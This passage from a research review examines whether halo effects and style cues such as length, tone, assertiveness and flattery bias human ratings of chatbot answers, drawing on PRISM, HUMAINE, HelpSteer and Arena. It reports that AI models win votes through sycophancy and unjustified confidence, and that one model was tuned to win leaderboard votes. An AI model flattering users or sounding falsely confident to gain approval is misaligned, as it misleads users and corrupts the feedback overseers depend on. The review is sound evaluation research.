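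This doesn't rule out a halo. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom bring out differences in trust and safety, and a participant who has just discussed recipes may see no reason to think about either. A tie can also hide a small effect, since someone who trusts their favourite slightly more may still choose a tie. When trust does matter, people seem able to judge it separately. Prolific reports that cases where a participant prefers one model overall but the other on trust cluster in subjects such as health, law and relationships.

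HUMAINE's four qualities came from a pilot in which 514 Americans each held six conversations and rated them on 30 scales. Petrova and colleagues had expected the scales to form five groups, but the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, and the estimate means that the analysis could not separate the two. The team combined eight scales into a single quality, task performance and reasoning, with an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.969, which implies an average correlation of about 0.80 between the scales. The eight scales for trust, ethics and safety had an alpha of 0.925, which implies an average correlation of about 0.61.

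These correlations are far higher than those in the votes, but they are weaker evidence of a halo. Someone who rates generously will give higher ratings on all 30 scales, whatever they think of a particular model. This effect cancels out when people compare two models, because it raises the ratings of both. Participants may also have treated similar questions as the same question, which Eckes and Jin call inadequate discrimination.

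### Attribute ratings in the HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer datasets contain scores for each answer rather than only comparisons. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) wanted separate ratings for *HelpSteer* because an ordinary preference label doesn't record what made an answer better, so a model trained on such labels might learn to prefer long answers just because they are long. Their dataset has 37,000 samples with scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

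Each answer in that dataset had one rater. The follow-up, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 raters in the United States, at least three for each answer. The table gives the correlation of each quality with helpfulness in both datasets. The last column shows how well HelpSteer2's raters agreed in the final data, as a weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

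| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Thorndike became suspicious because the correlations in his officers' ratings were so even, whereas the HelpSteer2 correlations are very uneven. But complexity and verbosity are poor tests of a halo. An answer can be too long or too complex, so a rater who likes it has no particular reason to raise those scores. Coherence is a better test, since more of it is always good. Its lower correlation with helpfulness doesn't necessarily mean that raters judged the two separately. Nearly all the answers were coherent (the average was 3.64 out of 4), and raters agreed less about the differences, both of which would lower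 the correlation even if raters didn't separate the two qualities.

Correctness stands out because its scores are almost interchangeable with those for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in the correlation from 0.85 to 0.94 to better answers, since factual accuracy decides which answers are helpful when nearly all of them are coherent. This is plausible, but HelpSteer2's scores are averages over several raters, and averaging reduces noise, which raises correlations even if raters judge the same way as before.

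If we treat the agreement of 0.79 as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.92. If helpfulness and correctness were the same quality, and raters made unrelated errors when they scored each one, the two averages would correlate at about 0.92. The actual correlation is slightly higher, at 0.94, so the errors are probably related. A rater who gave an answer more credit than the others did for helpfulness would tend to do the same for correctness.

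A rater's private impression of the answer would have this effect, but so would an honest disagreement about the facts, because a rater who believes an answer is wrong should mark it down on both scales. The margin is also small, and weighted kappa is only a rough measure of reliability. Still, the comparison shows that the two scores are not two independent pieces of evidence about an answer.

Wang and colleagues also chose which ratings to keep partly by agreement. They kept the three raters who agreed most out of up to five per answer. They removed raters who consistently disagreed with others and dropped about 10% of samples because the helpfulness scores were too far apart. In all, they excluded about half of the ratings from the dataset. They also kept the three most similar judgments in HelpSteer3-Preference. This filtering works well against careless work, but it can also discard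 a correct rating when two raters accept a confidently stated mistake and a third catches it.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) adds a further set of judgments on the same answers. After scoring both answers on all five scales, each rater had to say which was better and by how much. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, so the choice reflects something that the score does not. This may be a real difference too small for a five-point scale, or something about the answer that the scales don't cover.

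The order of the questions could matter. HelpSteer2's raters scored the qualities before they chose between responses, which might encourage them to base the choice on the scores. A rater who chooses first may adjust the scores to fit that choice. The order didn't vary within either dataset, so we can't tell how much difference it makes.

UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, has separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, but Wang and colleagues note that these come from GPT-4. Correlations between the scores would therefore reflect how a model judges, not a halo effect in human raters. Other developers later turned the dataset into preference labels by averaging the four scores and choosing the answer with the highest average. These labels don't show which qualities the chosen answer scored higher on, even if GPT-4 scored each quality independently.

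### Quality profiles in PRISM

PRISM, from late 2023, combines ratings of answers with a survey of what people say they want. Participants first scored how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. They then held up to seven conversations, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants gave each answer an overall score. After the conversation, they rated the highest-scoring answer on seven qualities: how well it reflected their values, and how creative, fluent, factual, diverse in viewpoints, safe and helpful it was.

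PRISM participants rated separate qualities, such as factuality and safety, only for the winning answer and only after they had chosen it, so the data are poorly suited to detecting a halo within a single comparison. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the ratings of seven qualities for each of the 21 models. Across models, the average correlation between these qualities is 0.92. The models that people rated most factual were nearly the same ones they rated most creative, safe and helpful.

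The 0.92 shouldn't be compared with the 0.56 from HUMAINE, because averages over many people contain much less noise than individual votes and so correlate more strongly. A good part of the 0.92 is also probably true halo, since the models differed greatly in general ability. Chen and colleagues found that 12.9% of the answers stopped in mid-sentence because of a length limit, while others repeated themselves or made up the user's next message. A model that often does such things really is less fluent, informative and helpful.

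Errors in the ratings of different qualities appear to be related. Chen and colleagues split the raters at random into two halves and built the profiles separately for each half. The correlation between the two halves' averages for the models ranged from only 0.35 for safety to 0.83 for fluency. Averages from all the raters together are more reliable, and the usual correction for group size raises the range to about 0.52 to 0.91. If the errors left in these averages were unrelated from one quality to another, no two qualities would be expected to correlate above about 0.88, and safety would correlate less than that with every other quality. The average correlation across all pairs of qualities is 0.92.

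When one half of the raters placed a model too high or too low on one quality, they tended to do the same on the others. This resembles the pattern Stanley reported in individual raters' scores for different traits. A halo would explain it, but so might differences in generosity, since some raters score every quality high. The two halves also read different answers, so a model that happened to write better answers for one half would get higher averages from that half on every quality. All of these correlations are uncertain because they cover only 21 models.

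However, the profiles also reflect judgments of the separate qualities. Chen and colleagues subtracted each model's average across all seven qualities, which they call common perceived quality, from its rating on each one. A model might be more creative, for example, than its overall standing would suggest. These relative strengths were fairly reproducible, with correlations between the two halves of raters ranging from 0.40 for creativity and helpfulness to 0.72 for factuality.

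They also helped to explain other people's ratings. Participants who put an unusually high priority on a quality gave higher scores to models that other participants saw as relatively strong on it. The average coefficient was 0.29 (standard error 0.08). It was 0.93 with the full profiles, before the subtraction. When Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the wrong quality, it averaged −0.06. If raters had formed only one opinion of each model and filled in all seven scales from it, matching each priority with the right quality would have made no difference.

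Chen and colleagues' result is good evidence that people perceive distinct qualities in models' answers. It is not evidence that relative strengths raise everyone's ratings, since the effect depends on what each person cares about, and it is small on a scale of 1 to 100. We also can't tell from it how much of the common perceived quality is real and how much is a shared impression, because they removed that common part, where a halo would be, before testing whether anything remained. Separating the two would require checking the answers' facts and safety independently.

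### Separate labels and instructions

If one overall label mixes several qualities, developers can try asking for a separate label for each. In BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets from Peking University, annotators judge separately which of two answers is more helpful and which is more harmless. A clear explanation of how to pick a lock could be rated more helpful than a refusal but less harmless.

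With separate labels for two qualities, a developer can train a model for each and decide how to balance them. A single label would force each annotator to weigh the qualities privately. When an annotator rates a different answer higher on each quality, the labels also show that the annotator didn't simply choose a favourite and rate it higher on both.

But separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness can still contain a halo, and it would be particularly hard to see. The two qualities often conflict for dangerous requests, so accurate ratings of them should be negatively correlated. Suppose the true correlation is −0.40 and a rater's impression of the answer adds to both scores. With the formula from the previous section, an impression variance of 0.5 and no noise, the observed correlation would be (−0.40 + 0.50)/1.5, or about 0.07. The ratings would look almost independent, and a developer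 might wrongly conclude that annotators had judged the two qualities separately.

Asking concrete questions may help more than separating the ratings. Both datasets define harm with a list of categories but have no such list for helpfulness. A pleasant tone should have less effect on a rater's judgment of whether an answer gives instructions for a weapon than on whether it seems "safe".

HelpSteer2-Preference instead uses instructions that rank four considerations: following the user's instructions, correctness, formatting, and clarity. If these conflict, raters should favor the higher-ranked one. They should search the internet when unsure about correctness, and prefer an answer that admits uncertainty if the question has no definite answer. These rules directly oppose letting an answer's manner affect judgments of its substance, at least in raters who notice the answer's errors.

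The same guidelines also leave room for impressions. Raters can't call a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look harder for small differences. The guidelines tell them to choose "slightly better" only if the answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well, so that the difference is minor or a matter of personal preference. About a third of all pairs received this overall verdict. Averaging across raters will have produced some of these verdicts, but if raters mostly followed the rule, presentation and taste decided a good share of the dataset's labels.

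HUMAINE participants could declare a tie on a quality, and often did. Under this rule, a rater has to name a winner even between two equally good answers, and may do so by which writer they like more. Wang and colleagues do leave out the 22% of pairs on which raters' choices average about zero when they train reward models. That removes cases in which raters' tastes differ, but keeps those in which they share the same taste.

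### What raters' reasons can reveal

HelpSteer2-Preference's raters explained their choices in about four sentences on average. Wang and colleagues had a language model check one justification for each pair against a long list of factors. Only 5.9% of these justifications discussed what they call stylistic factors, such as how friendly, engaging, funny or authoritative an answer was, and 1.4% discussed sycophantic ones, such as whether it agreed with the user's beliefs. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that their instructions to focus on substance worked.

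The 5.9% depends a lot on what counts as style. In the same analysis, 38.0% of justifications discussed how well written an answer was, 19.7% how concise or focused it was, and 13.5% how well structured it was. Wang and colleagues put these qualities in a separate group because they are close to the five that raters were supposed to judge. That is a reasonable way to check whether raters followed the guidelines, but the 5.9% is not evidence that presentation hardly mattered.

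The method used to classify justifications also makes a large difference. A simple keyword count found terms for correctness in 12.9% of justifications, while the language model classified 61.4% as discussing correctness or completeness. The model also classified 63.7% as discussing how informative an answer was, but only 16.0% as discussing how truthful it was. Raters can judge an answer informative without checking its claims, so many justifications that appear to be about substance may rest on judgments that a confident manner can influence.

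Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group of raters who judged the same pairs without the instructions, so they could not tell whether the instructions worked. Even with such a group, a large difference in the justifications would be hard to interpret, because people who know they should judge substance will also know to cite it.

Justifications also share the weakness that Nisbett and Wilson found in their students' accounts of themselves, since a rater influenced by a halo can sincerely cite correctness. PRISM provides some evidence on this. After rating the winning answer's qualities, participants scored how far each quality had been a reason for choosing it. Chen and colleagues compared these reasons with the participants' own perceptions and with measured features of the text. On a standardised scale, a reason's association was 0.55 with the perceived quality of the same name,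 0.03 with the text feature designed to match that quality, and 0.05 with length. The associations with the features were even smaller after accounting for the perceived qualities.

People's reasons therefore show what they thought they saw in an answer, but very little about what was in the text. Part of the gap is an artefact, however. Participants answered both sets of questions together, in nearly the same words ("This response..." and "I chose this response..."), which would make their answers similar anyway. The text features are also crude. The factuality measure, for example, counts numbers and capitalised words, so a false date scores as high as a true one. A better measure of accuracy might relate more strongly to the reasons.

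When Chen and colleagues entered all seven perceived qualities together, each reason had an association of 0.20 to 0.58 with its own quality and, on average, no more than 0.07 with the others. People who said they chose an answer for its creativity had generally seen it as creative, not just as good. This is some evidence that the ratings don't all come from a single opinion, although we would also expect it from people who want their answers to be consistent.

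People's comments are more informative when they are about something concrete. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings, even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. A rater can see an answer's length directly but has to reach a conclusion about its accuracy, and may not know what led to that conclusion.

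Raters' justifications could still help detect a halo in an experiment that changes only an answer's tone and pairs each version with the same rival answer. If raters cited accuracy more often in favour of the warmer version, the tone must have changed either how accurate the answer seemed or how willing they were to mention its accuracy. Asking some raters to mark false statements would help distinguish these two effects.

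## Style and tone cues that colour judgments of substance

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of chatbots' answers to test whether sounding confident makes them seem more accurate. This early experiment used models that are now long out of date. Most later evidence comes from ratings and votes in which nobody deliberately varied such cues, so it covers many more answers but is harder to interpret.

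### Assertive and hesitant answers

Hosking and colleagues had five models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. In separate conditions, they gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously and uncertainly, like someone unfamiliar with the topic, to write assertively and persuasively, like someone who knew it well, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A baseline condition had no style instruction.

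One group of raters marked errors in the 1,500 answers, a second rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves checked 300 answers, about 60 per condition, for each type of error. The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Instruction | Factual errors according to raters | Factual errors according to the researchers |
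|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters missed most of the errors in the baseline answers and nearly all of them in the assertive ones. They did much better with hesitant answers, where they found errors at more than half the researchers' rate. As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the raters found fewer. A real difference in accuracy can't explain this, because it would have moved both rates in the same direction.

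The researchers' figures are weak evidence, however. With about 60 answers per condition, the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly eight answers and could be chance. The researchers also knew what they expected to find. The raters' figures cover far more answers and would suggest a bias even if hesitant and assertive answers were equally accurate.

This is a halo on another quality, since the raters were asked about factual errors rather than which answers they liked. It may only be the weak form, because any raters who didn't check facts on Wikipedia or Google, as instructed, would have had little except the tone to go on.

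Ratings of repetition are better evidence of the strong form, because readers can see that an answer repeats itself without any outside information. The researchers found repetition in 5.1% of baseline answers and 10.5% of assertive ones, while the raters found it in 3.2% and 1.2%. Again, the researchers' 10.5% is only about six answers.

The experiment also didn't hold the claims fixed, because each instruction produced a new answer rather than a reworded one. The hesitant answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The hesitant instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so removing refusals left a different selection of answers in that condition.

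Complex language had much less effect than an assertive tone on whether raters noticed factual errors. Raters found about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although Hosking and colleagues had expected technical language to make a writer seem knowledgeable.

Hosking and colleagues also occasionally showed raters an answer that the model had written to a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements, and the researchers had told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Raters still marked these answers as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, though they did not mark them down for repetition or formatting.

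Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early opinion of an answer and then expect to find errors if they think it is bad. That would be a halo effect in the general impression sense. But some raters may have taken "factually incorrect" to include giving the wrong answer to the question, which is closer to what Eckes and Jin call inadequate discrimination.

In a regression of the overall scores on ten types of error, refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller weight. A confidently stated mistake may therefore have little effect on a preference label, because raters are less likely to notice it and may not lower the score much even if they do.

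Asking about errors first seems to change this somewhat. When raters had just checked an answer against the list of errors, their overall scores correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error than the scores of raters who had never seen the list. Part of the increase may only reflect each rater's consistent opinion of the answer. Still, the result suggests that question order matters, which the HelpSteer datasets could not show.

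Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Different people rated style and quality, so the correlations can't come from one rater's impression influencing both ratings. Raters could share a liking for assertive answers, but good answers may also sound more assertive because their content is more definite.

Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. At the same level of rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B wrote more assertive answers than Cohere's Command 52B. Meta had used reinforcement learning to train its model on its own new answers, guided by raters' preferences, while Cohere had fine-tuned its model on preference scores. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because the models also differed in size, developer and training data.

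Later work supports the view that raters are lenient about factual errors. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Raters may have missed the errors, or noticed them and cared less. Rating each dimension of quality separately significantly improved the ratings of model judges, particularly on factual accuracy, but not those of the crowd. A separate question about accuracy should have helped if people had noticed the errors but given them little weight, so they probably missed many of them.

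### Length, layout and refusals in PRISM

Chen and colleagues estimated how much each feature of an answer's text adds to its PRISM score out of 100, holding the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen constant. Length had the largest weight, with 5.56 more points for an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference in length between answers to the same prompt, on a logarithmic scale). The same increase in relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered the score by 2.14. For comparison, a person's highest and lowest scores for answers to one prompt typically differed by 52 points.

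These weights alone can't show a halo effect, because each person gave each answer only one score. Ratings of separate qualities are better evidence. Longer winning answers seemed more factual to the people who chose them, with a standardised association of 0.09 after accounting for the other features. Lists and headings were associated with higher perceived helpfulness (0.07). Chen and colleagues' crude measure of factual content had an association of only 0.01 with perceived factuality.

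The PRISM result suggests a halo effect, in which people mistook length for accuracy, but doesn't prove it, because a longer answer may simply contain more facts. The measure of factual content counts figures and names per 100 words, so it wouldn't show that a long answer has more of them in total. Participants also judged whether the answer was "factual and informative", and someone who gave a longer answer credit for being informative may well have been right. An experiment that padded answers without adding any facts could settle this.

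A halo effect is hardly needed to explain how people judged refusals. They saw answers with more refusal language as less helpful and less creative, which is mostly a correct judgment of an answer that doesn't do what they asked. The penalty was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where people may have seen more reason for caution.

When both answers came from the same model, length still had a positive weight (1.84 points) and refusal language still had a negative one (−0.81). The preference for longer answers therefore isn't only a preference for models that write more. The weights are smaller here, perhaps partly because two answers from the same model tend to be more alike.

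### Flattery and confidence in HUMAINE

Prolific did a similar analysis of 49,383 votes in HUMAINE. A language model scored the conversations on 14 features, including how far each model achieved the user's goal and how much it flattered or agreed with the user without good reason (sycophancy).

The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means that the feature makes no difference. If an advantage of one standard deviation on a feature has an odds ratio of 1.28, even odds of winning become 1.28 to 1, a 56% chance.

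Prolific calculated some of these figures in two ways. The pooled odds ratio ignores which models were competing, so it may partly reflect a preference for stronger models. To find the within-model effect, Prolific added the strength of each model to the regression, as in the Bradley–Terry formula:

log odds that A wins = (s_A − s_B) + γ(x_A − x_B),

where s is a model's general strength, x is the feature's score in that conversation, and exp(γ) is the odds ratio. The table gives the within-model results, with the chance of winning for an answer that is one standard deviation ahead of an equally strong model's answer.

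| Feature | Within-model odds ratio | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.31 | 57% |
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.28 | 56% |
| Fit with the user's situation | 1.21 | 55% |
| Sycophancy | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.96 | 49% |
| Good calibration | 0.91 | 48% |

An answer is well calibrated if it sounds only as confident as the evidence justifies. Participants slightly disfavour such answers, which fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that assertive answers get higher ratings, and extends it to much newer models. But this doesn't confirm their more important finding, that assertiveness makes errors harder to notice. A participant may have preferred the overconfident answer because it seemed more accurate, or because hedging is tiresome to read.

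The odds ratio for sycophancy falls from 1.33 in the pooled data to 1.12 within models, which removes about 60% of the effect on the regression's logarithmic scale. This drop implies that models with higher sycophancy scores tend to be stronger. Prolific instead attributes it to weak models happening to be sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, so that pattern would make the pooled figure too low. The implication is hard to reconcile with Prolific's remark that the models which rely on flattery are near the bottom of its ranking.

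The odds ratio of 1.12 might also be too low, for two reasons. First, a model that flatters everyone will win some votes because of it, and the regression will count those wins as part of the model's general strength, so the correction may remove some of the real reward for flattery along with the spurious part. Second, sycophancy probably varies less among one model's answers than between different models' answers, so scoring errors make up more of the measured difference within a model, which pushes the odds ratio towards 1.

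Such errors are likely because a language model did the scoring. It might mistake ordinary friendliness for flattery, and it can't reliably judge whether an answer's confidence is justified unless it knows the facts. Prolific ran into a related problem when it had a language model explain people's choices and turned the explanations into new features. When the same features were scored without knowledge of the choices, they made Prolific's predictions slightly worse.

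The results for sycophancy show that people reward it, but not that it changes their judgment of anything else. Prolific found almost no correlation (0.04) between sycophancy and a language model's score for achieving the user's goal, and controlling for that score did not change the effect of sycophancy. So people did not prefer flattering answers because those answers were more useful, at least as the language model measured usefulness. But participants may have either liked the flattery itself or thought the answers more useful because of it, which would be a halo effect. The results can't distinguish these explanations because the language model scored usefulness separately, so its score would not reflect a change in the participants' judgment.

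Prolific could test whether the more flattering model also wins more votes on task performance. It reports one group of votes in which participants chose the friendlier model even though it had accomplished less, which looks like liking without a halo effect.

### Do people really prefer longer answers?

Length has the largest weight of any feature in PRISM, but in HUMAINE it slightly lowers the chance of winning. The most plausible explanation is that the answers in PRISM were much too short. They came from late-2023 models with a cap on length, and half had 57 words or fewer. Chen and colleagues detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants, and requests for shorter answers from only 7%.

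Doubling a 57-word answer will often add something the reader wanted. Adding words is less likely to help when the answer already fills the screen, as answers from the 2025 and 2026 models in HUMAINE often do. Participants there praised some models for being thorough and complained about walls of text from the same models. Hosking and colleagues found a similar turning point in older answers, whose quality ratings rose with length until the answers began to repeat themselves.

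The two datasets also differ in that PRISM uses scores and HUMAINE uses votes, but this probably isn't the main reason. The website Chatbot Arena also uses public votes to rank models, and a 2024 analysis of those votes found that length mattered more than any other feature of style.

A more plausible explanation for the conflict is that the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted words, whereas Prolific used a language model's verbosity scores. The model may rate a padded answer as more verbose than an equally long one in which every paragraph is useful. Prolific writes that long answers win when they are more complete and lose when they are empty. If the verbosity scores do reflect padding, Prolific's odds ratio of 0.96 partly measures a dislike of padding, and people could still prefer a longer answer that tells them more. Repeating Prolific's analysis with word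 counts would show how much of the conflict remains.

Neither result shows a halo effect on its own. The only hint of one is in PRISM, where longer answers received higher factuality ratings, though this may not hold for answers that are already long.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features alone predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices in held-out data.

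No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers also had an advantage. The regression did not control for which model wrote each answer, so these effects are pooled across models, and Prolific's figures suggest that such effects can change considerably after a correction.

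A more basic difficulty is that agreeing with someone is often right. If a user correctly says that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, a good answer should agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. Their main measure is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. The table gives this gap in percentage points for three datasets.

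| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, much of the raters' apparent preference for agreement is a preference for agreeing with people who are right. Answers that agree have an advantage of 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships. Correctness doesn't fully explain the preference, though, because in the Chatbot Arena data the advantage was largest where agreement was least appropriate.

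Bhattacharjee and colleagues think how developers collected the judgments may explain the difference. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users judging answers to their own prompts, while the HH-RLHF raters played the part of the user. Community Alignment recruited raters from five countries to study their different values, which may have made the raters think harder about whether a claim deserved support. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differed in their prompts and models.

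Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since a category needed only just over 100 pairs to appear in the results. Like Sharma and colleagues' analysis, the figures don't account for the models' general strength, even though the two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models.

A preference for agreement can arise without a halo effect. A voter who asks whether they were right to snub a friend may prefer the answer that says yes because they enjoy the support or because they believe they were right. Neither reason requires the agreement to change their view of the answer's clarity, safety or other qualities.

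Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to showing a halo effect, because the raters were not the users who stated the beliefs. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. For each prompt, raters chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and one that agreed convincingly. To make the false answers persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. Five people judged each pair, without access to the internet.

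The raters usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Since they had no stake in whether the user was right, vanity can't explain their mistakes. Persuasive writing probably made some false claims seem true, much as an assertive tone did for Hosking and colleagues' raters. But some raters may already have held the misconception, and all of them chose between answers without rating each one's accuracy. The experiment also didn't test the same false claims in dull prose, so it couldn't measure how much the style contributed.

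### Leaderboards that correct for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models from the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers to their own prompts. If people like long and heavily formatted answers, a model can rise in the ranking by writing them. In August 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) introduced a correction for this called style control.

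Prolific's within-model correction estimates the effect of a feature after accounting for the strength of the models. Li and colleagues used the same kind of equation to estimate the strength of the models after accounting for the features. They controlled for the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, they used the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

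Controlling for style noticeably changed the ranking. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o for first place. Length had a far larger effect than formatting.

These changes show that votes correlated with style, but not that style misled voters. Li and colleagues point out that a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write answers that are both longer and better. Controlling for style would then remove credit for real quality. A style-controlled ranking is therefore not a ranking by substance, although it does show which models' positions depend most on the features it controls for.

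Arena later extended the method to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, where Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and a language model's classification of each model's tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. According to Arena, neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They lost even to very negative ones, possibly because some users had asked the model to insult them. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after the correction, and Claude 3.7 rose.

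The experimental Llama's fall is notable because Meta had built the model for this kind of contest. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A developer can evidently build a model to win votes, and some of this model's success was associated with tone and formatting. However, the 64% is a pooled figure, and cheerful answers may also be better ones.

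Voters also respond to things other than an answer's content. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

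Arena's main ranking appears to use style control by default. When a user pointed out that the company's public "text style control" table lacked a model from the live top ten, a maintainer updated the table, in the discussion andreferretti, in *Text style control is out of sync*, started. The ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covers 427 models and 9.24 million votes. These were the top five:

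| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,512 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 |

On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, the 20 points between first and fifth place give the leader about a 53% chance of winning a vote against the fifth-place model. One standard deviation of extra sycophancy has about the same effect in HUMAINE. The sites and measures differ, but a modest difference in manner could plausibly reorder the leading models. The original version of style control wouldn't prevent this, because it corrects for length and formatting but not for flattery.

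Prolific's attempt at a correction had a smaller effect. It rebuilt its ranking without the contributions of sycophancy, length and unjustified confidence, and the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.99. Some models still moved several places. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth, and GPT-5.2 Chat rose from tenth to seventh. Prolific also estimates that superficial qualities decided 6.6% of contests in mid-2025 and nearly 9% in 2026. It attributes the rise to closer competition, not to more flattering models, because a slight preference for one answer's style is more likely to decide the vote when both answers are about equally useful.

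## Whether raters judge the assistant's character or the answer

A voter who picks the warmer of two equally useful answers may like the character it conveys, or may find it easier or more enjoyable to read. The difference matters because an opinion about the assistant's character could affect how the voter judges its answers on other tasks, even ones where warmth doesn't help. This should not happen if the voter only liked the prose of one answer.

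### Why character might matter

Susan Fiske and her colleagues identify two main dimensions in people's impressions of each other: warmth, or whether someone means well, and competence, or whether they can act on their intentions. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) summarises this work and treats warmth as the primary dimension. Warmth here includes trustworthiness and kindness as well as friendliness.

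Moral character and warmth don't always occur together, since a swindler may be friendly and an honest accountant may be cold. Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014), in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, therefore distinguished the two and argued that moral character matters more when people judge others. A later review, *Moral Character in Person Perception*, reaches the same conclusion from correlational, experimental and archival studies, but adds that warmth still conveys information of its own.

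This distinction matters for chatbots because many of the cues researchers have studied, such as cheerfulness and enthusiasm, are signs of friendliness rather than honesty. An honest assistant would admit when it was unsure, yet HUMAINE participants slightly disfavoured well-calibrated answers. They may still value honesty, because a participant can see that an answer hedges but often can't tell whether the hedging is justified.

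Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, argue that people often judge whether a person is good, not whether an act is wrong. In one experiment they describe, participants thought it worse for a man to beat up his girlfriend than to beat up her cat, but thought the man who attacked the cat was more cold-hearted and sadistic. In another, participants hiring an executive would rather pay one candidate an extra $1 million in salary than hire someone who had asked for a $40,000 marble table.

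On this view, people care about an act partly because of what it reveals about character. They learn more from acts that are rare, extreme or require sacrifice, and more from bad acts than from good ones, since people may do good things for ulterior motives. If raters read chatbots' answers this way, they might penalize a sneering remark in a correct answer more than a wrong date, because anyone can get a date wrong. Factual errors carried little weight in Hosking and colleagues' overall scores, which would fit this view, but their raters also missed most of the errors.

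The comparison may not hold. Uhlmann and colleagues' examples concern moral judgments, while a rater may only need to decide whether a spreadsheet formula works. People also care about character because it helps them predict how someone will treat them in future. That gives a regular user a reason to judge a chatbot's character, but not a paid rater who will never knowingly use the same model again.

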